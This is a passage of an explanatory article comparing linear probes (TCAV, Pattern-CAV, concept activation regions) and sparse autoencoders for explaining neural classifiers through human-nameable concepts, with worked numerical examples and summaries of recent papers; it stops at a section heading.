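# Explaining neural classifiers through concepts: autoencoder-learned codes and linear probes compared

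## What does it mean to explain a classifier through concepts?

A neural classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "zebra" or "horse" for a photograph, or Sports or Business for a news article. Between the input and the decision, the network computes long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Concept-based explanation restates these numbers as properties that a person can recognise and name, such as "striped" or "gives sports statistics", and estimates how much each property contributed to the decision.

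Researchers obtain the concepts in two main ways. They can choose a concept, label examples of it and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the network's internal numbers. Or they can train an autoencoder, a small second network that learns a set of candidate concepts without labels, and then name those concepts.

### Where the evidence lies and what it is

A classifier with the classes World, Sports, Business and Technology assigns Sports to a short article about a basketball club that finished "a record fourth quarter eleven points ahead". To find out why, an engineer might begin with input attribution, which scores each word by its influence on the output. (For images, the result is usually a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels.) The highest-scoring words might be "record", "quarter" and "points", which could all appear in a bank's earnings report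 too. The scores show which words influenced the output, but not whether the network treated them as match statistics, as financial terms, or as something else that happened to go with Sports in its training data.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a general limit of attribution: it identifies the parts of the input that matter for a prediction but does not show how the network processes them. Different attribution methods can also give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. *MACE* (2020), a paper on extracting concepts from image classifiers, reports that saliency maps tend to highlight almost the entire object and look nearly the same for the predicted class as for any other.

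*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment that tested whether explanations help people tell which cue a classifier depends on. The pictures had captions, so a classifier could recognise a cab from either the vehicle or the word "cab". One model depended on the object and another on the caption, which the experimenters established by testing each model with only the object or only the text. Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then had to say which cue a model depended on. They were almost always right when shown scores for the concepts themselves, but only 52% answered correctly when shown saliency maps, about the rate expected from guessing. The study was small, and it was close to a best case for concepts because the two possible cues were easy to name in advance.

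Heatmaps show location, which a concept's name alone does not. The image classifier in *Show and Tell* (2025) gives both a short list of the concepts that contributed most to a decision such as "toy store" and a map of where each one appears in the picture.

### Activations and directions

Concept methods analyze what happens inside a network, so they split the classifier f at a chosen layer and write it as f(x) = h(g(x)). The function g consists of the layers up to the split and maps the input article x to an activation a = g(x), the vector of numbers computed at that layer. The function h consists of the remaining layers and maps a to a score for each class. Since h receives only a, any information about the article that affects the decision must be in a.

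The researcher chooses where to cut the classifier. *ConSim* (2025), a study of concept explanations for text classifiers, cuts at the penultimate layer (and swaps the letters g and h for the two halves). In DistilBERT, a small language model often used as a text classifier, the activation at this cut is the vector for a special marker at the start of the text.

A real activation has hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough for the arithmetic. Let the basketball article have the activation a = (3, 1, 2). A direction is a vector in the same space that stands for a concept. Let v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1, stand for "sports statistics". The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

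v · a = 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4

This number measures how far the activation extends along v, and researchers interpret it as the strength of the concept in the input. If an article about a bank merger had the activation (0, 4, −1), it would score −0.8 on the same direction.

We can add two more directions, u = (0, 1, 0) for "mentions a company" and w = (0.8, 0, −0.6) for "quotes a speaker". The basketball article scores 1 on u and 1.2 on w. All three directions are perpendicular to each other (their dot products are zero), so the three scores rebuild the activation exactly: 3.4v + 1u + 1.2w = (3, 1, 2). The list (3.4, 1, 1.2) is a small concept code, which holds the same information as the activation but has a named concept for each entry.

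### The assumption that concepts are directions

Probes and autoencoders both depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. Nothing guarantees that a trained network does this. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and they complain that much of this work treats the hypothesis as a slogan. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every concept that a network uses corresponds to a direction. The weak version makes that claim for only some concepts, which makes it very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those concepts.

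"Linear" covers several properties. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three: a simple probe can read the concept from the activation, moving the activation along the concept's direction steers the output, and the activation is a sum of such directions. For example, *How to track your tangent space* (2026) suggests that a language model could represent the word "Paris" as the sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with no "baseball". A probe needs only the first property, but an autoencoder also needs the third because it rebuilds activations by adding directions together.

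For classifiers, the supporting evidence goes back to 2016. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) recount in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that Alain and Bengio showed that year that linear classifiers could extract properties such as the presence of a cat or a dog more easily from deeper layers of vision networks. There is also a structural reason to expect linearity near the output. If the cut falls just before the last layer, h usually computes each class score as a dot product between the activation and a weight vector for that class, so h can only use what lies along those weight vectors. This argument does not extend to every layer. Lee and colleagues point out that the theoretical results for language models cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained this mismatch.

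Some concepts are encoded in other ways. Lee and colleagues collect cases from language models in which the days of the week and the months lie on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. A recurrent network (one that processes a sequence step by step) stored a word's position in the text in concentric layers. A single direction can't represent position on a circle, because projecting the circle onto a line folds it flat, and days on opposite sides of the fold get similar scores. Reading the day correctly requires at least two directions together. These cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues propose testing the remaining claim separately for each combination of network, layer, concept and dataset.

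### More concepts than dimensions

A three-dimensional space has room for only three perpendicular directions. If the article classifier also has to represent "mentions the weather", any new direction of length 1 must have a dot product with an absolute value of at least about 0.58 with at least one of v, u and w. If the dot product is 0.58 with all three, an article with one unit of weather and nothing else would score 0.58 on each of sports statistics, companies and quoted speech. Garg and colleagues call this interference.

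Interference is much milder in large spaces, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues show this with a standard construction in which each direction has random entries of equal size, half of them negative on average. In a large space, two such directions are almost always close to perpendicular. By the formula in their proof, about 6,450 dimensions are enough for a million directions in which every pair has a dot product below 0.1, with 99% probability, and about 9,200 are enough for a billion. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions.

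The scheme works only if few concepts are present at once. With pairwise dot products below 0.1 and concept strengths of at most 1, three active concepts distort a reading by less than 0.3. With ten active, that limit rises to 1, the maximum strength of a concept. Garg and colleagues prove that if k of m possible concepts are active, about k² log m dimensions are enough to read every concept to a fixed accuracy with dot products, and that no arrangement can do much better. A non-linear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. So a network can represent concepts as a sum of directions in a space too small for any linear probe to read them all accurately.

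Their analysis also distinguishes the vector that a concept adds to the activation from the vector that reads the concept back out. Their example uses the concepts "cat" and "happy". Suppose, for illustration, that "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" by taking the dot product with (1, 0) would give 0.6 for the happy vector, even when no cat is present. The vector (1, −0.75) avoids this error, because its dot product is 1 with the cat vector and 0 with the happy vector. A probe's weights are a reading vector, whereas an autoencoder's dictionary consists of vectors to add, so the two can point in visibly different directions for the same concept.

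Superposition would also explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret. A neuron is one entry of the activation, and if there are more concepts than neurons, some neurons must respond to several concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. But neurons can mix concepts even when there are enough neurons for every concept, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues. The three-number example has exactly as many concepts as neurons, yet the first neuron's value of 3 comes partly from sports statistics (3.4 × 0.6) and partly from quoted speech (1.2 × 0.8), because the directions do not line up with the neurons. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026)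 have recently argued that neurons are far more readable than the field had assumed.

### Two ways to find the directions

In the supervised approach, a researcher first chooses a concept, such as "sports statistics". The researcher then collects articles that contain such statistics and articles that do not, runs both sets through g, and fits a linear probe to separate the two groups of activations. The probe's weights give the direction, which is called a *concept activation vector* when it is used to explain the classifier. Because the labels define the concept, this method can only find concepts that someone thought to label.

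The unsupervised approach learns directions first and names them afterwards. A researcher gathers activations for many inputs and trains an autoencoder to reconstruct each one as a weighted sum of directions from a shared dictionary. A sparse autoencoder limits each sum to a few directions. The coefficients on the directions form the input's concept code, and one entry of the code together with its direction is called a latent. In matrix form, A ≈ ZD, where the rows of A are the activations, the rows of Z are their codes and the rows of D are the dictionary directions. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs that most strongly activate a latent and proposes a name for it. This can reveal concepts that nobody had thought to list, but training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't require a latent to have a sensible name.

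Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, argue that supervised concept learning and autoencoders differ less than they appear to. For the supervised approach, they study concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that compute concept scores first and decide from those scores. The concept layer in these models has the same form as a row of linear probes. In their account, both approaches choose a set of directions in activation space and describe each input by a non-negative amount of each direction. They differ in whether human labels or the reconstruction of activations guides the choice. The resulting directions can therefore be compared, but this does not settle which set explains the classifier better.

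### Four separate questions

Suppose a tool gives "sports statistics" as the reason the classifier labeled the basketball article Sports. A reader can doubt this explanation in four ways, and evidence that resolves one doubt often doesn't resolve the others.

A probe that accurately detects a concept in new articles is good evidence that the concept is present in the activation. A failed probe is weaker evidence of absence, since the concept may lie on a curve or follow a slightly different definition. Lee and colleagues give an example from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "white piece" against "black piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

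A concept label can be wrong even when the direction it names captures real information in the activation. For example, articles with sports statistics are full of digits, so a direction that separates them from other articles may track digits in general. It would then also score highly on a company's accounts, and "sports statistics" would be the wrong label. This can happen both with linear probes, whose labels come from the training examples, and with autoencoder codes, whose labels come from someone's reading of the top inputs.

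An explanation is faithful if the classifier actually uses the concepts it names. Suppose h computes the Sports score as (1, 0, 0.5) · a, which gives 4 for the basketball article. Sports statistics contribute 3.4, quoted speech contributes 0.6, and "mentions a company" contributes nothing because the weight on the second entry is zero. If the other class scores also ignore that entry, the decision doesn't depend on company mentions, even if a probe can detect them perfectly. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a representation forms, which probes can establish, from whether it is used. Testing use requires an intervention, in which the concept is removed from the activation (an ablation) to see whether the output changes as it should.

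*Can a person understand it?* People may find an explanation clear and convincing even when it reflects nothing the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper points to similar results for neural networks, where probes and sparse autoencoders can both yield plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Conversely, a classifier may well decide by a concept that has no natural human description. Barez and colleagues define "concept" broadly enough to include such reusable pieces of information.

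## How is a linear probe trained and turned into an explanation?

Linear probes began as a way to monitor a network layer by layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image network and trained it to predict the network's own classes from that layer's activations. They compared these probes to thermometers because a probe measures a layer without changing the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet dataset, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell almost steadily with depth and reached 31% after the last block of layers.

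Deeper layers put information about the image into a form that a linear classifier can use, and a probe measures only this usable part. A layer can't add information about the image, because it computes its output from earlier layers.

Alain and Bengio pointed out that a probe could also predict labels other than the network's classes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues built an explanation method on this idea in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They trained probes for concepts such as "striped" and measured how the classifier's output changed with movement along each concept activation vector (CAV). They called the method Testing with CAVs (TCAV).

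### Training the probe

Suppose an engineer probes the news classifier from the previous section for "sports statistics", using the activations of 50 articles that contain them (the set P) and 50 random articles (the set N). If the classifier is a DistilBERT model, each activation is a vector of 768 numbers. In an image network, a layer's output is usually a grid with several numbers at each position, and Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into one long vector.

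The probe has a weight vector w and an offset b. Logistic regression turns the sum w · a + b into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and training minimises this loss:

L(w, b) = −(1/|P|) Σ log σ(w · a + b) − (1/|N|) Σ log(1 − σ(w · a + b)) + λ‖w‖²

The first sum runs over the activations in P and the second over those in N. Confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. For example, an article with sports statistics adds 0.11 to its sum if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, but 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The last term is the regularisation penalty, which grows with the length of the weight vector.

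A linear support vector machine replaces the logarithms with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t(w · a + b)), where t is +1 for concept examples and −1 for the others. This loss is zero when an example is far enough on the correct side of the boundary, so only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side affect the fitted w and b. Researchers use both kinds of probe to compute CAVs.

The engineer then tests the probe on articles held out of training. (Kim and colleagues used a test set one third the size of the training set.) If the probe does much better than chance, the engineer scales w to length 1 and keeps it as the CAV, v = w/‖w‖. High accuracy on this test shows that the activations contain something that goes with the concept, though this may only be a correlated feature. For example, in *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) reached 74% average accuracy with probes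 trained without any examples of their concept, compared with 81% for normal probes.

The choice of counterexamples also affects the direction. For example, if the engineer uses company accounts instead of random articles, the probe can't succeed just by detecting digits. Kim and colleagues call the resulting direction a relative CAV. For "striped", they used dotted and meshed textures as counterexamples, which gives a direction for stripes as opposed to other patterns.

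### Perfect separation and the role of regularisation

A probe trained on 50 concept examples and 50 counterexamples will almost always classify all of them correctly. Requiring w · a + b to equal exactly +1 for each concept example and −1 for each counterexample gives 100 linear equations, while the probe has 769 adjustable numbers (768 weights and the offset). These equations have a solution unless the activations are degenerate, for example because the same article appears twice with different labels. This is true whatever the labels mean, so the probe could fit randomly shuffled labels just as well.

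Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes on a late layer of ResNet-50 for 148 object concepts from Broden, a collection of images with detailed concept labels. They used 50 positive and 50 negative images for each probe. All 148 probes separated their training images perfectly, but their accuracy on new images averaged 81%. Training accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a network represents a concept.

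When the probe separates the examples perfectly, doubling w and b moves all the probabilities closer to 0 or 1 and lowers the loss further. Without a penalty, the weights therefore grow without limit. The term λ‖w‖² prevents this.

The penalty also helps to choose the direction. The 100 equations leave 669 dimensions of freedom, so a huge number of weight vectors fit the training data equally well. The squared penalty favours the shortest of them, while a penalty on the absolute values of the weights favours vectors with many zeros. In Bayesian terms, using the squared penalty amounts to assuming in advance that the weights follow a normal distribution. Nobody knows whether this holds for real concept directions, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues left out regularisation for that reason. Without regularisation, however, the direction depends on the training algorithm. Plain stochastic gradient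 descent moves towards the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets, while Adam, another common algorithm, gives a noticeably different direction. A CAV thus depends partly on training settings that have nothing to do with the network under study.

One remedy is to reduce the number of entries in the activation before fitting the probe. Alain and Bengio did this by averaging each channel of an image layer over all positions, or by keeping a fixed random subset of the entries.

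### From a direction to a TCAV score

So far the probe has only established that the concept is readable. To connect it to the decision, Kim and colleagues move the activation a tiny distance ε along v and measure the change in the score of class k, which the second part of the network, h, computes:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h_k(g(x) + εv) − h_k(g(x))]/ε = ∇h_k(g(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h_k lists how fast the class score rises with each entry of the activation. Its dot product with v is the directional derivative, also called the *sensitivity* of the class to the concept for input x. In the three-number example from the previous section, the Sports score was (1, 0, 0.5) · a, so the gradient is (1, 0, 0.5). The direction for sports statistics was (0.6, 0, 0.8). The sensitivity is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so each extra unit of sports statistics raises the Sports score by 1.

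The TCAV score summarises this for a whole class. It is the share of the class's inputs with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of inputs x in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in class k)

If 170 of 200 Sports articles have a positive sensitivity to sports statistics, the score is 0.85. A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost all inputs towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes almost all of them away, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

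The TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as a sensitivity of 5. If h is linear, as it usually is after the penultimate layer, the gradient, and therefore the sensitivity, is the same for every input. The TCAV score for a single CAV can then only be 0 or 1. Values in between come from earlier layers or from averaging over several CAVs.

With this method, Kim and colleagues found that two well-known image classifiers relied on red for fire engines and on stripes for zebras. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although the networks had not been trained on gender labels. For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that the concept "arms" mattered more than the others they tried.

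They also ran the captioned-picture experiment from the previous section, where the right answer was roughly known. The caption matched the picture more often in training for some of the four networks than for others. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture. The TCAV scores followed both patterns. This is decent evidence that TCAV can detect what a classifier uses, though a picture and a printed word are much easier to tell apart than most concepts.

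### Testing against chance

Because a probe can separate almost any 50 examples from any other 50, even a meaningless set of images produces a CAV and a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore test whether a score differs from what a random direction would give.

The baseline TCAV score is 0.5 by symmetry. When the "concept" is itself a random set of images, compared with a second random set, swapping the two sets reverses the direction v. This flips the sign of every sensitivity and changes a TCAV score of s into 1 − s. Both orders are equally likely, so the scores average 0.5.

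To test a real concept, the researchers keep the concept examples fixed and retrain the probe against many random sets, typically 500, to get a TCAV score for each. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, halving the usual significance threshold to correct for testing two hypotheses. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras but failed this test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

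However, a concept can pass the test easily and still hardly matter. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across 500 runs, for example, a mean of 0.53 is enough (t ≈ 3.4). The retraining also varies only the random examples, so if all the "striped" photos happen to show fabric, every run has the same flaw.

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied how much the results change with the random examples. The variance of the CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The variance of the TCAV score may not fall in the same way. If many inputs have a sensitivity near zero, tiny changes in the CAV still flip the signs of those sensitivities, and an analyst might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Averaging the score over s independent runs divides its variance by s.

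Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, blame the hard cutoff at zero and replace it with a gradual one. They divide each sensitivity by τ, its standard deviation due to noise in the CAV, and use Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, to convert the result to a number between 0 and 1. A sensitivity of 0.1 with τ = 0.2 counts as Φ(0.5) = 0.69 instead of 1, and a sensitivity of −0.1 counts as 0.31 instead of 0. If the noise is roughly normal, this number is the probability that the sensitivity would still be positive with unlimited examples. They also advise training one CAV on all available examples instead of the usual practice of dividing them among many CAVs.

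More examples can only make the CAV converge, though. They do not help if it converges to the wrong direction.

### Probe weights and the effect of the concept

The vector that reads a concept can differ from the vector that the concept adds to the activation, as with "cat" and "happy" in the previous section. A two-number example shows how this can reverse a TCAV score. Let

a₁ = c + n and a₂ = n

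where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and n is noise that varies independently of c. The noise could be any other property of the input that affects both entries.

A probe that used only a₁ would often be wrong, because a₁ = 1 could mean that the concept is present and n = 0, or that it is absent and n = 1. Subtracting a₂ gives the concept exactly, since a₁ − a₂ = c. The best probe therefore has weights along (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1. Adding the concept, however, changes only a₁, so it moves the activation along (1, 0).

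Now suppose the class score is 2a₁ + 3a₂, so its gradient is (2, 3). With n = 0.5, an input without the concept has the activation (0.5, 0.5) and a score of 2.5. Adding the concept gives (1.5, 0.5) and a score of 4.5. The true effect is +2 for every value of n, but the probe direction gives a sensitivity of 2 × 0.71 − 3 × 0.71 = −0.71.

| Direction | Vector | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
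| Probe weights | (0.71, −0.71) | −0.71 | 0 |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | +2 | 1 |

With the probe direction, TCAV would show the concept always counting against the class, when it always counts in favour. The arithmetic is correct, but it measures the effect of raising a₁ and lowering a₂ together, which adding the concept never does.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) use essentially this example in *Learning how to explain neural networks* and take their terms from brain-imaging research. In these terms, the probe's weights are a *filter*, which extracts the concept, and the direction in which the concept moves the data is a *pattern*. The filter depends heavily on the noise. If the noise moved the activations along a different line, the filter would have to turn to keep cancelling the noise, but the pattern would stay the same.

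Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, therefore propose the Pattern-CAV. Instead of predicting the label from the activation, they predict each entry of the activation from the label t. The slopes of these regressions are cov(a, t)/var(t), which for a concept that is either present or absent equals the difference of the class means:

v = mean of activations with the concept − mean of activations without it

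In the example, the noise has the same average in both groups, so it cancels and leaves (1, 0). The Pattern-CAV has no penalty strength to tune. It also scales correctly with the entries of the activation. Multiplying an entry by 10 multiplies that part of the mean difference by 10, but divides the corresponding weight of an unpenalised logistic regression by 10.

An existing probe can also be converted by multiplying its weights by the covariance matrix of the data and dividing by the variance of the target. Brain-imaging researchers use the resulting values, called *Haufe coefficients*. In the example, the conversion turns (1, −1) back into (1, 0). *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because raw weights can be large at brain locations that have no relevant signal and only help to cancel noise.

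To see which direction is more accurate in real networks, Pahde and colleagues planted concepts in images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They could then run the same image through the network with and without the timestamp and subtract the activations to get the true direction. The mean difference was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine were, across all the convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16 and on three datasets. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as expected from the example.

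Their evidence about the TCAV scores is weaker. They generated pictures of birds in which a single body part determined the class, so a classifier had to use that part. The Pattern-CAV gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks, while probe directions fell short in two. But distance from 0.5 is the same in either direction, so a probe that wrongly gave 0 instead of 1, as in the worked example, would have received a perfect mark.

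How much the choice matters in practice depends on the noise. In Fisher's discriminant, a closely related linear classifier, the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the mean difference, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group. The weights and the mean difference therefore point the same way if the noise is equally strong in all directions. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) compares mean-based directions with those from support vector machines in seven image networks and reports average cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.90, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are perpendicular. Real directions thus tend to agree better than those in the worked example, whose cosine similarity is 0.71. The sensitivities can still have opposite signs if the gradient is nearly perpendicular to both directions.

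The mean difference can also mislead, because it assumes that the noise is independent of the concept. If n is 0.5 higher on average in the examples with the concept, the mean difference becomes (1.5, 0.5) and the estimated effect rises from 2 to 4.5. The direction (1, −1) would still detect the concept perfectly. Pahde and colleagues recommend the mean difference for measuring or removing a concept's influence, and probe weights for deciding whether an input contains the concept. This seems right if the examples with and without the concept are otherwise similar.

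### Concepts that need a region

Neither direction works if the concept's examples are scattered on opposite sides of the activation space. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, illustrate this with a classifier for tigers, lions, zebras and cows. Suppose the activations of the four classes lie at the corners of a square:

- tiger (1, 1) and zebra (−1, −1), which have stripes
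- lion (−1, 1) and cow (1, −1), which do not

A linear last layer can separate the four classes, for example by using each corner as the weight vector for its class. But no straight line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones. The difference of means also fails, because both groups have their mean at (0, 0).

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the linear probe with a support vector classifier that uses a radial kernel, a function that measures how close two activations are. A new activation counts as "striped" if it lies near striped examples, wherever those are in the activation space. The set of all such activations is the *concept activation region*. Trained on 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept, these classifiers were considerably more accurate on new inputs than linear probes in networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species.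 The advantage was largest in the deeper layers, where linear separation is harder because there are fewer dimensions.

A region has no single direction along which to take a derivative, so the TCAR score is instead the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region. Its correlation with the share of inputs that human annotators had labelled with the concept was 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 on the three datasets, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

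They conclude that TCAR gives the more faithful picture, but the comparison favours it by design. TCAR measures how often a concept occurs in a class, as do the human labels, whereas TCAV is supposed to measure whether the concept changes the class score. The formula for TCAR does not involve h, so a concept that is always present in a class would still score 1 even if the last layers ignored it. Regions are better for finding out whether a network represents a concept, but they don't show whether the network uses that concept.

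### What a probe costs

Most of the effort goes into collecting labelled examples of the concept, since random counterexamples take almost no work to gather. Broden has about 50 images per concept on average, according to Wenkmann and Garreau. Schmalwasser and colleagues varied the number of examples for three networks and recommend at least 60. With 60 each, the 148 concepts in the study by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues would need 8,880 positive examples, though one image can serve several concepts. The examples can be reused for any classifier that takes the same kind of input, but the probe must be retrained for each network and each layer.

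Computing time depends on the size of the activations and how many times the probe is retrained. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 100,352 entries once flattened, and some recent image networks have layers with more than a million. Schmalwasser and colleagues needed 135 seconds to train one support vector machine, on average across the layers of ResNet-50. At that speed, the 500 runs for a significance test would take about 19 hours for one concept in one layer.

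Their own method, FastCAV, took 1.1 seconds per direction, or about nine minutes for 500. It subtracts the mean of all examples from the mean of the concept examples. When there are as many concept examples as other examples, the result is half the difference between the two groups' means, so it points in the same direction as the Pattern-CAV. Across the networks they tested, FastCAV was on average 46 times faster than a support vector machine, with similar accuracy on new images.

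FastCAV directions were also more stable across different sets of random images. In ResNet-50, directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.40 for support vector machines. FastCAV's speed advantage hardly matters for smaller activations. For example, a support vector machine took less than half a second per concept in a chest X-ray classifier.

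## How does an autoencoder learn a concept code?

An autoencoder uses only activations, without labelled examples, to learn a dictionary and a rule for turning each activation into a concept code.

### Dictionary learning

Autoencoders solve a general problem called dictionary learning. Given a matrix A of activations, the task is to find codes Z (one row per input) and a dictionary D (one row per direction) whose product is close to A:

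minimise ‖A − ZD‖² over Z and D

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Without further conditions, the solution can be useless. For example, D could contain one direction per neuron, which makes Z equal to A. The error is then zero, but the code is no easier to interpret than the original numbers.

The result therefore depends on the constraints. Rocchi and colleagues put the main methods for finding concepts without labels into this one formula and show that they differ only in what they require of Z and D:

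| Method | Constraint | Effect on the code |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Each row of Z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere | Every input has exactly one concept |
| ICE | The directions are perpendicular and have length 1 | There are at most as many concepts as dimensions |
| CRAFT | Z and D have no negative entries | Concepts can add to an activation but not subtract from it |
| SAE | An encoder computes Z, with at most k non-zero entries per row | Each input has a few concepts from a dictionary of any size |

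ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations, 2019) cuts images into segments and clusters the segments' activations. It treats each cluster as a concept and the cluster's centre as that concept's direction. Each segment can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows both a wheel and some grass.

Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, requires the directions to be perpendicular. This allows mixtures, but the amounts can be negative, and it is hard to say what −2 units of "grass" would look like. Rocchi and colleagues give ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) as the example, although the full title of the ICE paper includes "Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors", which suggests that its main version belongs with CRAFT.

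CRAFT (2023) uses non-negative matrix factorisation, so it describes an activation as a sum of parts. It only works on activations without negative entries, because non-negative amounts of non-negative directions can't add up to a negative number. It also has to solve a small optimisation problem to find each new input's code, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the code in one step.

### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

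An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation a into a code z, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximate activation â:

z = σ(Ea + b)

â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + c

The matrix E has one row for each of the m latents. The encoder takes the dot product of each row with the activation and adds an offset from b, as a linear probe does. The non-linearity σ then sets most of the results to zero. In the simplest SAEs, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The decoder multiplies each dictionary direction by its amount in the code, sums the results and adds a fixed offset c.

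Each latent thus has two vectors, a row of E that reads the concept and a direction d that adds it. These can differ for the same reason that "cat" and "happy" needed separate reading vectors in the first section. If the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), an encoder row of (1, −0.75) responds to the first direction but not to the second.

Training adjusts E, b, c and the directions to make the reconstruction â close to the activation a, while the classifier stays fixed. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) divides the squared reconstruction error by the squared distance between the activation and the batch's average activation. This loss is 0 when the reconstruction is perfect and 1 when it is no better than using the batch average.

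### Three directions in two dimensions

Suppose a dictionary has three directions for activations with only two entries:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 2d₃, so the code (0, 0, 2) rebuilds it exactly. But it also equals 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂, which gives the code (1.2, 1.6, 0), and mixtures such as (0.6, 0.8, 1) work too. All of these codes have zero reconstruction error, so minimizing that error alone doesn't determine which one to use.

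The original SAEs settle this with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the code:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The L1 cost of 2d₃ is 2, compared with 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 for d₁ and d₂ together, so the penalty favours the code with one active latent. (The directions need a fixed length for this to work. Otherwise the SAE could double every direction and halve every amount, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.)

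The penalty also makes the amounts too small. With λ = 0.4, using 2 units of d₃ gives a loss of 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Using 1.8 units rebuilds the activation as (1.08, 1.44), with a squared error of 0.04. The loss is then lower, at 0.04 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.76. No other code gives a lower loss, so the SAE understates the concept by 10% even though its dictionary contains the right direction.

Sparsity also affects which directions the dictionary learns. Suppose d₁ represents "mentions a company" and d₂ represents "reports a loss", and they usually occur together in a ratio of 3 to 4. The sparsity penalty for each unit of this combination is 1.4 with separate latents, but only 1 with a single latent for the combined direction d₃. Training therefore favors a latent for the combination, even if the classifier treats the two concepts separately. We can't tell from the activations alone whether d₃ is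 a third concept or just a common mixture of the other two.

The code also assumes that 2d₃ means twice as much of the same concept as d₃. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges this assumption with experiments on language models. Hewitt trained a single steering vector (a vector added to activations to change the output) that steered for a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered well for one task, but whose sum steered for an unrelated one. He searched for these vectors deliberately, so natural activations may behave more predictably. Still, the experiments show that a network can respond to a sum of directions in ways that their individual concept labels would not predict.

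### Choosing which latents stay active

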